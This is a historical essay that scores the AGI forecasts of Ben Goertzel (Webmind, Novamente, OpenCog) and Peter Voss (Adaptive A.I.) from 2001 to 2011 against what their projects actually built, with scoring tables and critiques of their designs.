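The program was the Webmind AI Engine. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a memoir from the week after the company shut on 2 April, Goertzel (2001) recalls that the first investment, in early 1998, was enough for only a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* article then brought in money from wealthy readers, and venture capital followed in 1999. These investors did not necessarily endorse his schedule. One venture capitalist told prospective backers that they would become incredibly rich if the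 company built a thinking machine, and would at least have something to talk about at parties if it failed.

At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil, but only about 45 worked on the AI Engine. *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues from March and April 2001, places roughly 30 of those 45 in Belo Horizonte, 14 in New York and one in Melbourne.

The team twice thought it had almost finished. In 1999 its separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and motivation seemed to be fitting together, and Goertzel believed real intelligence was "just around the corner". But the core software could not support so many modules, and the Brazilian office had to rewrite it. By the end of 2000 the new code was nearly complete and the team was ready to start teaching the system. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to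 run all the modules together, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. Each experiment took so long that the team could not search for good values for the system's hundreds of interacting settings.

The proposed fix was another, smaller redesign. A Brazilian engineer had just rewritten the most critical thought processes of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines of a faster language, which renewed Goertzel's hopes. By then the company was out of money. An overseas media company had negotiated for eight months over a large investment and then pulled out. Many potential customers were internet firms that were now laying off staff. A final round of investment fell through after a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news.

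Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and a slow start in selling the simpler products. He admitted that a thinking machine was taking longer than he had first projected, but did not think the company had to fail because of the delay. He wished he had raised five years of funding in 1998. That money would have lasted until early 2003, about when he now expected the first version.

### The April 2001 timetable

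Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, wrote that with new funding the surviving team would complete version 1.0 within 18 to 24 months, between October 2002 and April 2003. This program would know "who and what it is", hold intelligent conversations and learn from its experience in various domains. If the money came quickly, the first moderately intelligent conversations would come in 2002. "Within another couple years" the team should be able to make the program rewrite its own source code, so self-improvement would begin in late 2004 or early 2005.

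Goertzel expected version 1.0 to be significantly stupider than people overall, though smarter in many particular areas. Within a couple of years of its release, by about 2005, there "may be" a version competitive with humans in overall intelligence, and within a few more years there would "probably" be one dramatically smarter. The 2005 forecast of human-level AI was therefore hedged, and it depended on version 1.0 arriving on time.

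In the same essay he also bet, with no funding condition, that the Internet would become a coherent intelligent system within ten years. The traditional economy would then be dead, and producers and consumers would use AI systems to negotiate prices directly with each other.

*Digital Intuition* gives wider ranges. In March 2001 Goertzel estimated that version 1.0 would take one to three years (2002–2004) and that a version able to modify its own code would take one to three more (2003–2007). A few paragraphs later he gave the first estimate as "1–4 years". He called the forecasts "very gutsy claims" and acknowledged that AI researchers had often made similar ones and failed to fulfil them.

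A rough calculation suggests that he also overstated the team's progress when he described the engine as "¾ finished". If the AI team grew steadily from five people in mid-1998 to 45 in March 2001, it had put in about 70 person-years. The remaining quarter would then take about 23 person-years, or nine months for a team of 30, which is a reasonable guess because he said a few dozen people were staying on. But he allowed 18 to 24 months, which for 30 people is 45 to 60 person-years. On that schedule, the engine was only a little over half finished.

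The kind of work that remained was a bigger source of uncertainty. The team had to make the program run several orders of magnitude faster, for which Goertzel allowed three to six months, and find good values for its settings. Then the team had to raise what he called an "unformed infant" to the point of intelligent conversation, which nobody had ever done with a program. In his memoir of the same month, Goertzel wrote that in creative research "you can hardly ever be sure about anything", which is a good reason to distrust an 18-month schedule for such research.

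### Six goals for version 1.0

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. For version 1.0 the environment was the Internet, and he listed six goals.

| Goal | Could an outsider have tested it? |
|---|---|
| Converse in simple English, to express its own insights and gather information | Yes, with a panel of judges |
| Learn what people and other AI systems prefer, asking questions where necessary, and supply information to suit | Yes, by comparing its choices with those of simpler software |
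| Communicate with other AI Engines in KNOW, a formal language built for the purpose | Yes, but passing would prove little, since ordinary programs exchange data all the time |
| Write files of its insights and discoveries, in KNOW or simple English | Only in part: the files are easy to check, but a judge must decide whether they contain insights |
| Report on its own state and adjust its settings to serve its other goals better | Yes, by measuring its performance before and after |
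| Predict economic, financial, political and consumer data from numbers and news | Yes, by waiting for the outcomes |

Goertzel set no pass mark for any of these goals, so a dispute over a mediocre result would have been hard to settle. Prediction was the easiest goal to test, but success at it would have been poor evidence of general intelligence. His company had already found that its market predictor did not need the full AI Engine.

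The list would have been a harder test if one system had to pursue all six goals and apply what it learned from one to another. Goertzel did set a standard for the whole system: a majority of intelligent people, including computer scientists, should find it intelligent and self-aware. A poll could have shown whether the system met this standard. But users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, had credited it with understanding, so computer scientists' votes would have been better evidence than the public's.

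### The Novamente design

Nobody provided new funding for the AI Engine, and Goertzel started over in 2001 with Novamente, a system written in C++ by a team partly based in Brazil. The name suggests "new mind" and is Portuguese for "again".

Novamente's memory was a graph, as Webmind's had been. Nodes stood for things such as objects, concepts and actions, and links for the relations between them. In Webmind's version, the sentence "John gives the book to Mary" became a "give" relation joining John, Mary and a particular object, and a second relation recorded that the object was a book. Both relations carried numerical weights, because most of such a system's knowledge is uncertain.

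A system with limited memory also has to discard most of its observations. Goertzel's example was a mind that keeps the generalisation "birds fly" but forgets the individual birds it saw. Even with no memory of a bird falling, it can infer that birds can fall, because birds fly and flying objects can fall. Novamente did this kind of reasoning with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), an engine that combined formal logic with probability theory.

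A second component, MOSES, learned procedures. Given a specification of what a small program should do, it evolved a population of candidate programs, using probability theory to make the search more efficient than random mutation. A third, called economic attention allocation, determined which pieces of knowledge and procedures got processing time at any moment.

In an October 2007 interview (Nason 2007, *Ben Goertzel*), Goertzel explained why he thought he needed all three. In principle, he said, each could lead to a thinking machine on its own. In practice, each would suffer a combinatorial explosion, in which the computing power it needed would grow exponentially as problems became more complex. For example, a virtual dog with ten basic actions has 100,000 possible five-step routines and ten billion ten-step routines. Goertzel's solution was for the components to hand subproblems to each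 other. MOSES would help PLN discard unpromising lines of reasoning. PLN would use what the system already knew to predict which kinds of program were worth trying, so that MOSES did not have to search blindly.

Novamente's chances depended on this cooperation. If it worked, the explosion would set in only for very large problems; otherwise, the system would be an assortment of narrow tools in one shared memory. Goertzel told Nason that the full explanation was in a 350-page manuscript he might never publish, so outsiders had to take much of it on trust. Webmind was a reason for caution, since its modules had also fitted together well in theory, but the assembled system had been too slow to use.

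Another process, map encapsulation, created new concepts. If the nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" were often active together, the system would create a new node for cat-related things, which it could then use in reasoning like any other concept. Goertzel (2007) thought the same process could give a machine a self. The machine would recognise patterns in its own behaviour and store them as a concept, building a model of itself. This model would change its behaviour, which would give it new patterns to find. Grouping things that occur together is a standard problem in statistics, but the idea that repeating it would lead to self-awareness was a conjecture. Goertzel said this would follow "if you get that feedback to work".

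Finally, somebody had to teach the system. The team called the untaught AI Engine "Baby Webmind". They planned to give it an environment of computer files, and expected it to understand a remark about moving house by comparing it with moving a file to another directory. Novamente instead controlled a humanoid figure in a 3D simulated world built on a video-game engine. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could type messages to Novamente. Simulation was cheaper than robotics and easier to share among programmers in different countries.

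Goertzel based the curriculum on the stages of children's mental development described by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Novamente would begin at an infantile stage, learning by perceiving and acting. It would then move to a concrete stage with richer mental representations, and next to a formal stage with abstract reasoning and hypotheses. Goertzel took the last stage, called reflective, from later psychologists. At that stage, Novamente would understand itself well enough to modify its own mind. He wanted the system to master each stage before it attempted the next.

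### An infant in about a year

In a talk that appeared in early 2007, Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented perhaps 40% of Novamente's design (Goertzel 2007). He must have given the talk after May 2006, because he referred to the AGI workshop of "this past May". Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only recently gained three full-time staff. The team had done little work on language, and its simulated figure walked awkwardly. They were teaching the figure to play fetch and testing whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed, which Piaget called object permanence.

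Goertzel said that with "a bit more funding", a "fully functional" artificial infant was about a year away, and that it would take seven to ten person-years of programming and testing. Finishing in a year would therefore take seven to ten people, so "a bit more funding" meant enough to more than double his full-time team of three. Without new money, those three could have done the same work in two and a third to three and a third years, finishing in 2009 or the first half of 2010.

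This forecast is better than most of his others because it sets a modest goal and puts a number on the effort. It is less clear what would have counted as an infant. Object permanence, for example, is a weak test in a simulated world, because a program that records each object's last known position will "remember" a hidden ball, and a programmer can write one in an afternoon. The test is meaningful only if the system has learned from experience that objects persist, as babies do. Goertzel did intend it to learn this way, but he didn't list the abilities it would need to count as an infant.

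In the same talk he said Novamente might reach AGI within five years, given enough funding and if everything went right. Since the infant would take about a year, this left four years to raise it to general intelligence, much less time than a human child needs. He told Nason he had a "gut feeling" that Novamente would learn faster than a child, partly because millions of people in online worlds such as Second Life might help teach it. He compared this with Google, which had made its search engine smarter by using the links people put in their web pages.

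### Ten years, then seven

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which implies a date of 2016. He returned to the forecast at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where, according to a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), he said he had just seven years left. The blogger also noted the caveat about really trying.

Goertzel later explained that the ten years had been a guess about what a well-funded effort could achieve, not the date he thought most likely. This fits the title of the talk but not the countdown. If the Singularity was ten years of well-funded work away in 2006, and nobody had funded the work by 2009, it was still ten years away. Counting down to seven makes sense only if 2016 was a real deadline or he was joking. He may well have been joking, but a live blog is weak evidence either way.

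He gave several other dates at about this time.

- In the talk published in early 2007, he proposed 2020 as a date by which computer scientists could "quite possibly" achieve powerful AGI, given a concerted effort to fund it. He admitted that he had picked the year partly because it "has a nice ring to it". He expected the alternative route, copying the workings of the human brain, to take until about 2040.
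- In October 2007 he told Nason that a Singularity by about 2015 was "not an absurdity", and that one by 2020 should be "patently achievable" with a concentrated effort.
- In an interview from around 2009, he saw a "reasonable chance" of success within a decade, "especially" if the work was funded.

He was more cautious in front of other AI researchers. Proulx (2007) summarises an article that Goertzel published that year in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In it he argued that AGI might be achievable "within our lifetimes", and suggested that scenarios were better than single predictions when so much was uncertain. He also criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for being too confident about his dates, and wished that Kurzweil had given confidence intervals.

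These statements are compatible, because a person can believe that something might happen in five years, could quite possibly happen in 13 and should happen within a lifetime. But Goertzel did not give confidence intervals, so readers could not tell whether "not an absurdity" meant a probability of 2% or 30%. He gave his most optimistic dates to audiences that might include donors or recruits, and he ended his 2009 talk by saying that the project needed money and C++ programmers.

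### What Novamente had built by 2008

Novamente relied on its consulting contracts until the end of 2006. Goertzel ran a related company, Biomind, from 2002 to 2011, with a team that by his count included seven programmers and biologists. Biomind licensed software for analysing biological data to the Centers for Disease Control and to one of the National Institutes of Health. Goertzel did not regard this work as progress towards AGI, though some of it used components of Novamente. He said that the customers needed "fairly simple stuff" for finding patterns and analysing language, and that none of them wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself.

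In early 2007 the company decided to focus on characters for virtual worlds. Goertzel thought a small firm would do better in a single market, and this one was closest to his research. The main result was a set of simulated pets. At the 2009 summit he showed a dog in Second Life playing with two women, who he said were really Brazilian programmers. He used the scene to show how a physical setting can help a program with ambiguous language. The *New Atlantis* blogger, who knew some AI, thought ambiguity was an elementary problem the field had worked on from the start, and was waiting to hear of new progress.

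A virtual pet was a sensible product to build on the way to an artificial infant, since it also has to perceive, act and learn from a human partner. But a pet doesn't need language or abstract thought, and customers will accept one that learns a few tricks. By the end of 2008, Novamente had a partly built general design, a simulated world for teaching it, pets that could live in that world and some useful narrow software, but no artificial infant. Most of Goertzel's later forecasts are about OpenCog, which he launched that year.

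### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the April 2001 timetable counts as "condition not fulfilled", because the $100,000 grant Goertzel received for AGI research that year could not have paid a few dozen people for 18 months. The March 2001 estimate counts as a miss, because he did not make it depend on funding. He did have the company's AI staff in mind, but layoffs had probably already begun when he wrote it, so the risk of losing them was part of what he was forecasting. The same rule made de Garis's billion-neuron forecast a miss despite the closures at ATR and Starlab.

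The infant forecast is harder to score. Nobody is known to have provided the extra money in 2007, which favours "condition not fulfilled". His estimate of the effort can still be checked. If three people had stayed on the project full time, they would have put in seven to ten person-years by the middle of 2010, and there was still no infant. But the company was also making pets to sell, so it is not clear that they did. The estimate therefore looks too low but has not clearly failed.

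One forecast, about other people's work, came true. Goertzel (2007) had "a feeling" that AGI research would have a renaissance within 5 to 15 years, and that a single exciting announcement would be enough to start it. By 2022 DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the best-known AI laboratories, both had AGI as their stated aim.

| Forecast | When said | Target date | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
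| Webmind AI Engine 1.0 | March 2001 | March 2002 to March 2004 | None stated | Missed |
| Webmind AI Engine 1.0 | April 2001 | October 2002 to April 2003 | New funding | Condition not fulfilled |
| Engine rewrites its own code; a version may match humans | April 2001 | About 2005 | New funding, then version 1.0 | Condition not fulfilled |
| Internet becomes an intelligent system and the traditional economy dies | April 2001 | April 2011 | None | Missed |
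| Positive Singularity | 2006, recalled in 2009 | 2016 | "If we really, really try" | Too vague to score |
| Artificial infant | 2006 or early 2007 | About a year after funding | "A bit more funding" | Condition not fulfilled |
| Novamente reaches AGI | 2006 or early 2007 | 2011 or 2012 | Enough funding, and everything goes right | Too vague to score |
| Powerful AGI "quite possibly" achieved | 2006 or early 2007 | 2020 | A concerted funding effort | Too vague to score |
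| Revival of AGI research | 2006 or early 2007 | By 2022 | None | Met |
| Singularity "not an absurdity", then "patently achievable" | October 2007 | About 2015, then 2020 | A concentrated effort | Too vague to score |
| "Reasonable chance" of success | About 2009 | About 2019 | None strictly, but "especially" if funded | Too vague to score |

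## Voss's forecasts for Adaptive A.I., 2001–2010

Peter Voss's main forecast is easier to score than most of Goertzel's, because he did not make it depend on funding. In December 2005 he told an audience in Florida that his company, which he had started four years earlier, expected to have AGI in three to six years.

On 10 December 2001, Voss e-mailed friends and fellow futurists to announce that he would develop and sell a general intelligence engine, "probably also the first" (Voss 2001, *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*). He sought staff, partners and investors, and offered equity options, part-time posts and work from home. Programmers needed no AI experience, because he thought the project covered entirely new territory.

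He soon settled on the name Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2. In December of the next year, Voss (2002) advertised in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* for one or two people in Los Angeles to design, run and analyse training and testing tasks. They would work full time, mostly for equity and "satisfaction", with a little cash. Webmind's AI team had been far larger, but Voss's plan required less programming, because the company would build only the basic skills needed for learning and the machine would acquire the rest.

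### Five core skills

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described the design that August, in an early version of his chapter for the AGI book. He defined general intelligence as the skills a system needs in order to acquire knowledge in any domain. What mattered was how well it could learn, not how much it already knew. As a first approximation, he listed five things the engine must be able to do:

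- remember and recognise patterns in what it senses
- relate those patterns by similarity, difference and association
- learn and perform actions
- take in feedback from a system of goals
- adjust its own settings.

Voss believed that higher thought, including language, logic and abstract reasoning, was an elaboration of these five basic functions and required no others. He admitted that this was controversial, but his short schedule depended on it. If language, for example, needs its own mechanism, a company could perfect all five and still need a major invention to reach AGI.

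The engine had three parts: "probes" that sensed and acted, a central store of patterns, and control software that connected them. It ran in a simulated two-dimensional world because Voss thought robots would waste time and money. He cited Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as proof that high intelligence does not require full senses or movement. Keller's case supports his point fairly well, but Hawking's does not, because he grew up able-bodied.

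### Learning from a stream of inputs

Most AI systems of the time learned from a prepared batch of data and then stopped. Voss wanted his engine to learn continuously while it acted, roughly as follows:

1. A probe samples part of the world and turns it into a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as size or colour. The engine chooses where the probe looks and how closely, because the world contains more detail than it can process.
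2. The engine compares the list with the patterns in its store. Each pattern has a tolerance, which determines how different an input can be and still count as a match.
3. If the input matches, the engine moves the old pattern slightly towards it, which Voss called "nudging". If nothing matches, the engine stores the input as a new pattern.
4. The engine links patterns that occur together, follow one another or lie close together in space. When one becomes active, it makes the patterns linked to it easier to recognise.
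5. The engine learns actions from a trainer or by random exploration, and feedback strengthens or weakens the links between situations and actions.
6. It deletes patterns that turn out not to matter, and adjusts settings such as its tolerances and its rate of learning.

Voss kept the exact algorithms secret, but an invented example shows how nudging could work. Suppose the store contains a pattern with a width of 0.60 and a brightness of 0.30, and the engine allows a difference of up to 0.05 in each. An object with a width of 0.64 and a brightness of 0.28 matches. If the engine moves the pattern a tenth of the way towards the object, the pattern becomes 0.604 and 0.298. An object with a width of 0.80 does not match, so the engine stores a new pattern for it.

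If the tolerance is too wide, the engine will confuse cats with dogs, and if it is too narrow, the engine will treat every new view of the same cat as a new kind of thing. The right width also depends on the task, since a vet needs finer distinctions than a driver. Voss's answer was to let the engine tune its own tolerances. But each adjustment changes what the engine recognises, and therefore what it does and what feedback it gets, and the Webmind team had already failed to manage hundreds of interacting settings.

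Voss reported that the prototype could handle several complex patterns a second on an ordinary PC, with well over a million features stored. He had addressed larger scales only in theory. He thought AGI would be much easier than most experts believed, but expected that bringing the engine to human capacity would take "very substantial resources".

Voss, like de Garis, wanted to build a mind from neural networks, but he rejected de Garis's main method, evolutionary search. He argued that nobody has a single scale for measuring general intelligence, so the search has nothing to select for. Evolved designs are also hard to understand and repair. He thought such methods suited people who had run out of specific engineering ideas.

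Voss considered Novamente the project with aims closest to his own. In a section he wrote with Shane Legg, he objected that its programmers built in high-level reasoning by hand, so its symbols might mean something to the programmers but have no connection to anything the system had experienced.

### Why animals came before language

Voss planned to give the engine the learning ability of a higher primate or a young child before attempting language or formal logic. He considered both a "costly sideshow" until the engine reached that level.

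Voss also argued that the step from animal to human intelligence is small, citing genetics, the short time evolution took over it, and the way children develop. But a small biological difference can still be a hard engineering problem. Chimpanzees share nearly all our genes, but none has learned to discuss a textbook. The argument also made his schedule harder to defend. If animal-level learning is most of intelligence, building it is probably most of the work, and Voss wrote in 2002 that his near-term research "barely approaches" the cognition of higher animals.

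Voss also argued that concepts get their meaning from the senses. He discussed Cyc, a project that had spent years and millions of dollars entering common-sense facts into a database. He asked whether a computer's facts about cats and dogs mean anything to it if it has never seen or interacted with an animal. On this view, a program that starts with language learns words without learning what they mean.

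Voss was wrong to treat language as something that could only come late. Large language models such as GPT-4 learned mainly from text, without first acquiring the skills of a dog. Their makers trained them by back-propagation, which corrects a network's errors by adjusting its connections. Voss thought this method poorly suited to learning a little at a time, and he had a point, because the connections in these models usually stay fixed once training ends.

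### Three tests without a deadline

Voss proposed three initial tests in simulated worlds. In the first, the engine would watch over a building. It would learn the building's normal state just by looking, and a trainer would show it examples of minor problems. It would then report "green" for normal, "yellow" for minor problems and "red" for anything else. To save effort, it would scan coarsely and learn to look more closely when something seemed wrong.

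In the second test, the engine would control a movable eye in response to voice commands and name at least a hundred objects, while a trainer kept teaching it new ones. In the third, it would explore a maze with moving objects, learn which ones helped or hindered it, and find hidden rewards. A trainer could also teach it tricks, like a dog.

He acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times. The achievement would be one engine learning all three tasks without task-specific programming. These tests are better than Goertzel's six goals for Webmind because an observer could count the objects named and the alarms missed, and check whether anyone had changed the code.

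The tests still had a loophole. Voss allowed designers to use a configuration file to give the engine some behaviours in advance, and to attach custom probes. A designer who knew the tasks could put much of the solution in the file and probes without changing the engine. An independent examiner would have to add a fourth task that the company had never seen to rule this out.

Voss set no date for passing the tests, and a2i2 does not seem to have published results. Even a perfect score would have left the longer part of the work still to do. Voss listed the higher abilities that were to follow in ten items, most of them a single phrase, and did not estimate how long any would take. They included deduction, abstract concepts, language and the learning of logic.

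### "Three to six years"

Dienes (2005) posted a notice, *Job*, to a mailing list on 14 April, advertising for a chief technical officer at a2i2. The company had spent more than three years on a proof of concept and had recently moved from prototyping to full-scale development. The new officer would hire and manage up to 20–30 engineers and scientists under a "multi-year plan" for an engine with high-level cognitive ability. Commercial products would run on the engine, but the company would not design it for any one of them.

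Voss gave his forecast eight months later, on 10 December 2005, at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons" in Melbourne Beach, Florida. Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006) published the text in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* early the next year. Voss (2006) said of AGI, "I am convinced that this will happen in less than ten years." He added that a2i2 was working on it and that "our own projections are for it to happen in three to six years".

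Counting from the date of the talk, Voss predicted that AGI would exist before 10 December 2015 and that a2i2 would have it between December 2008 and December 2011. Counting from publication would add a few months. Voss attached no funding condition to either forecast. Near the end of the talk he repeated the shorter range, telling listeners to "look for it to arrive in three to six years".

These timelines were short even for that audience. Martine Rothblatt, whose organisation hosted the meeting, used Ray Kurzweil's charts to argue that computers would have human-level intelligence within twenty years, by about 2025.

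Voss promised a machine that would learn and understand at a human level and be aware of itself. It would reach a stage he called "ready to learn", a term borrowed from education, at which it knew enough to "hit the books" and continue by itself. It would be naive in some ways, since it would never have played with friends or lost a dog. But he expected it to improve itself quickly enough to become substantially better than people at reasoning and solving problems in months rather than years.

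This standard is demanding but usable, because an examiner could give the machine textbooks on several unfamiliar subjects, forbid any new programming, and test it a few months later.

Voss was this confident because he thought the necessary technology already existed and only needed putting together. He knew that the founders of AI had promised to solve the problem in five or ten years and had failed. He thought their failure had made the subject so unpopular that hardly anyone still worked on it. In the 2002 paper, he gave what he admitted was a caricature of the field, in which 80% of researchers rejected the idea of general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought a human-level machine was impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on something narrower, and 80% of those still left had poor concepts, leaving 16 researchers in every 10,000.

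Neglect could explain why nobody had built AGI, but it was not evidence that building it would be quick. Voss warned listeners that they might find no support for his claims in the AI literature. They could not inspect his prototype either, so they had little evidence besides his own judgement of it.

### Software for call centres

Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* reports that a2i2 completed its "first generation AGI engine" in 2008 and then went into business with it. That business, Smart Action, sold automated telephone service to call centres. Singularity Weblog also dates Smart Action's founding to 2008, but a later biography, CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*, gives 2009.

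io9's *I’m Sorry, I Can’t Connect Your Call, Dave* summarised a *New Scientist* report on the product shortly before its release. Callers could supposedly talk to it almost as naturally as to a person. It followed the conversation well enough to work out whom "she" or "you" referred to. If the line went dead, it phoned the caller back and resumed in the "mental state" it had been in before the interruption. Voss said it was much smarter than other telephone robots but "freely" admitted that it was far short of human ability.

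Neither feature required general intelligence. Any program that saves its place in a conversation can resume after a dropped call. Working out who a pronoun refers to is harder, but a call about a bill or an appointment usually involves only a few people, so the software has few candidates to choose from. Callers could judge whether the service was pleasant to use, but not whether it ran on a general learning engine or on rules written for telephone calls.

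Goertzel made a similar point at the time, saying that outsiders could not assess the system. He was a friendly rival of Voss and kept much of Novamente's design private too, but he was right. The useful evidence would have been how much new programming each customer required. If the engine worked as Voss had described in 2002, a trainer could have moved it from insurance calls to hotel bookings by teaching it.

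The product also departed from the order of work in the 2002 paper, which postponed language until the engine could learn like an animal. Voss first sold the engine as a telephone service, which works entirely through language. Either a2i2 had completed the animal stage without publishing the results, or it had taken a more direct route to language than he had recommended.

What the company called an AGI engine, finished in 2008, did not fulfil Voss's forecast, although his three-to-six-year range began that December. He had predicted that an AGI would educate itself and overtake people within months, but the product was far short of human ability. In 2014 Voss founded another company to develop a next-generation engine, saying that selling to customers had "essentially halted" the research.

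### A decade, with "sufficient funding"

Voss gave a more cautious forecast in an interview with Sander Olson. He thought AGI was possible within a decade, given "sufficient funding", and called the evidence "more indirect than direct". The interview refers to IBM's cat-scale brain simulation, which Modha (2009) announced on 18 November 2009 in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*. The interview must therefore be later, probably by no more than a few months if the simulation was still news.

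This forecast is too vague to score because "sufficient" in its condition could mean any amount. Voss's next company, AGI Innovations, secured $4 million and began a 30-month project, which may or may not have been enough. Without the condition, the forecast would have expired in late 2019 or 2020 and counted as a miss, since nobody had a machine that met his description.

The condition was reasonable, since Voss had said in 2002 that a human-scale system would need very substantial resources, but he left it out of his 2005 forecast. That forecast, like Goertzel's March 2001 estimate, had to account for the risk of running short of money. The condition he added four years later is therefore no reason to judge the 2005 forecast more leniently.

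His estimate of the labour is harder to check. If he was counting on the 20–30 staff mentioned in the April notice, three to six years meant 60 to 180 person-years. It is unclear how many of them he hired, or how much of their time went into the call-centre product.

Voss's remark about evidence is also less confident than his position in 2005, when he was "convinced". By the time of the interview, a2i2 had completed an engine and put it to work, and a general learner in daily use should have produced plenty of direct evidence.

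### Scoring Voss's claims

| Claim | When said | Target date | Condition | What existed by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general intelligence engine, "probably" the first | December 2001 | None | None | No date to check | Too vague to score |
| One engine learns all three test tasks | August 2002 | None | None | No known published results | Too vague to score |
| A commercial AGI engine | April 2005 | End of a "multi-year plan" | None | An engine in 2008, sold for call centres | Too vague to score |
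| AGI at a2i2 | December 2005 | December 2008 to December 2011 | None | Call-centre software | Missed |
| AGI anywhere | December 2005 | Before 10 December 2015 | None | Narrower systems | Missed |
| AGI far surpasses people within months | December 2005 | Months after AGI arrives | AGI arrives | No AGI by either deadline | Condition not fulfilled |
| AGI within a decade | November 2009 or soon after | Late 2019 or 2020 | "Sufficient funding" | No AGI | Too vague to score |

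The verdict on the commercial engine is the most open to dispute. Within four years of the April 2005 notice, a2i2 had a product on sale, which neither de Garis's brain project nor Webmind's AI Engine achieved. But the engine promised in the notice was one that could adapt to unforeseen situations and was not designed for any particular application. The company sold its engine for one application and published nothing that would let an outsider check whether it could learn another.

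## OpenCog's schedule for human-level AI by 2021

Voss kept his algorithms and test results private, so outsiders had little evidence by which to judge his schedule. But anyone could download the code of Goertzel's next project, OpenCog. By about the spring of 2011, its website also included its developers' forecast of "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021.

### From Novamente to OpenCog

In 2008 Goertzel's team extracted parts of Novamente, cleaned up the code and released it as OpenCog. Novamente shared the start-up costs with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Goertzel (2010) recalls in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he took the title of director of research there, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that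 OpenCog was outside its focus, and the tie weakened.

By then they also disagreed about safety. According to Goertzel, people around the institute believed that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He doubted that such a proof was possible and wanted to learn about the dangers by building and studying simple AGI systems.

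The first release contained a knowledge store, a scheduler, networking software and early versions of several AI components, including RelEx, a program that analyses English sentences. OpenCog was a framework that could support more than one design for a mind. Goertzel's own design was OpenCogPrime, later renamed CogPrime, which he described in an online book, *OpenCog Prime* (Goertzel, 2008). His forecasts depended on this design as well as the framework, because the software could work as intended and still not think if the design was wrong.

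In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of the OpenCog design, the same share he had given for Novamente more than three years earlier, in early 2007. The two designs differed, so the matching figures do not mean that the team had made no progress. Goertzel explained that commercial projects had largely determined which parts got built.

### Cognitive synergy and a game of catch

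OpenCog's shared memory, the AtomSpace, is a weighted graph like Novamente's, and its nodes and links are called atoms. As in Novamente, PLN handles reasoning, MOSES learns procedures, and attention allocation divides up processing time. Attention allocation also determines which atoms the system can move from memory to disk. DeSTIN, a separate vision system, was to find patterns in images and video that OpenCog could turn into concepts.

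As in Novamente, Goertzel expected the components to help each other overcome combinatorial explosions, which he called cognitive synergy. A scene in OpenCog's roadmap for 2009–2011 can illustrate the idea. Bill and Bob throw a ball to each other in a virtual world, and a person asks the OpenCog agent to use blocks to show what they are doing. The agent stacks red blocks to represent Bob and blue blocks to represent Bill, then moves a small green ball back and forth between the stacks.

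Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the agent has four red blocks and four blue ones, and that there are five places on the table to put them. Each block can go in any of the five places, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 layouts, even before the agent considers how to move its arms. If MOSES had to find a good layout by trial and selection alone, it would waste most of its time on layouts that look nothing like two people. The components could divide the work like this:

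1. Attention allocation narrows the facts. If the agent knows 1,000 facts, PLN could combine them in 499,500 different pairs. The request makes atoms about Bill, Bob, throwing and blocks more important, and importance spreads to related atoms. If 30 facts stand out, only 435 pairs remain.
2. PLN uses those facts to infer that catch needs two players standing apart and one object moving between them. If each player is a stack of one colour, the red stack can go in any of five places and the blue stack in any of the other four, which leaves 20 layouts.
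3. MOSES evolves a routine for stacking four blocks. The same routine works for both colours.
4. If PLN cannot work out whether a stack will stand, MOSES can help in return. Its trials show which stacks fell over, and the agent stores the results as new facts for PLN to use.
5. Another process creates a concept for "the blocks that represent Bill", so that the agent can talk about what it has built.

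In the last step of OpenCog's scene, the person asks where Bill is, the agent points to the real Bill, and the person has to explain that he meant the blocks. The developers planned to use PLN to resolve such ambiguities from context.

Cognitive synergy can fail whenever one component relies on another. Attention allocation has to choose 30 relevant facts before PLN has determined which facts are relevant. If it leaves out the fact that the players stand apart, PLN will search quickly through the wrong facts. The components may also all lack the same concept. If the agent has no concept of one object representing another, neither logic nor trial and error is likely to supply it. Synergy narrows a search only when at least one component can easily solve some part of the problem.

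When OpenCog published its schedule for human-level AI, its developers had not yet applied the central claim in practice. In March 2011 they were still using a simpler method than MOSES to learn behaviour in virtual worlds. They planned to integrate MOSES with PLN in a release due on 31 December 2012, so that each could learn from the other's results.

### Why the toddler came first

The 2009–2011 roadmap, written by early 2009, proposed an agent with the common sense of a young child, at least about its own virtual world. In the first phase, the agent would hold simple conversations about the objects around it. It would recognize, for example, that Bob does not know which cup a ball is under if he did not see someone put it there. In the second phase, it would carry out planned tasks such as the one with the blocks.

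The developers wanted the agent to do such things reliably, not only in a few rehearsed examples. They claimed that their software already had all the ingredients, and that the remaining work was "just" a matter of extending, tuning and integrating them. The quotation marks around "just" are theirs, and they were warranted, because if general intelligence comes from cooperation between components, integrating them is the main research problem.

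Goertzel had several reasons to start with a toddler. A young child has the everyday understanding that programs of the time lacked, and he thought a machine that had it could learn much of the rest from teachers and experience. He also thought such a machine would be safer to study than an adult-level one. He wanted to observe the thinking and ethics of artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, and to develop a theory before anyone decided whether to build something more powerful. Finally, he hoped that a convincing artificial toddler would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight and persuade governments and investors to pay for the next stage.

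Like Voss's plan, OpenCog's was to build a capable learner and then educate it. Voss postponed language, but OpenCog's toddler was to use English from the beginning.

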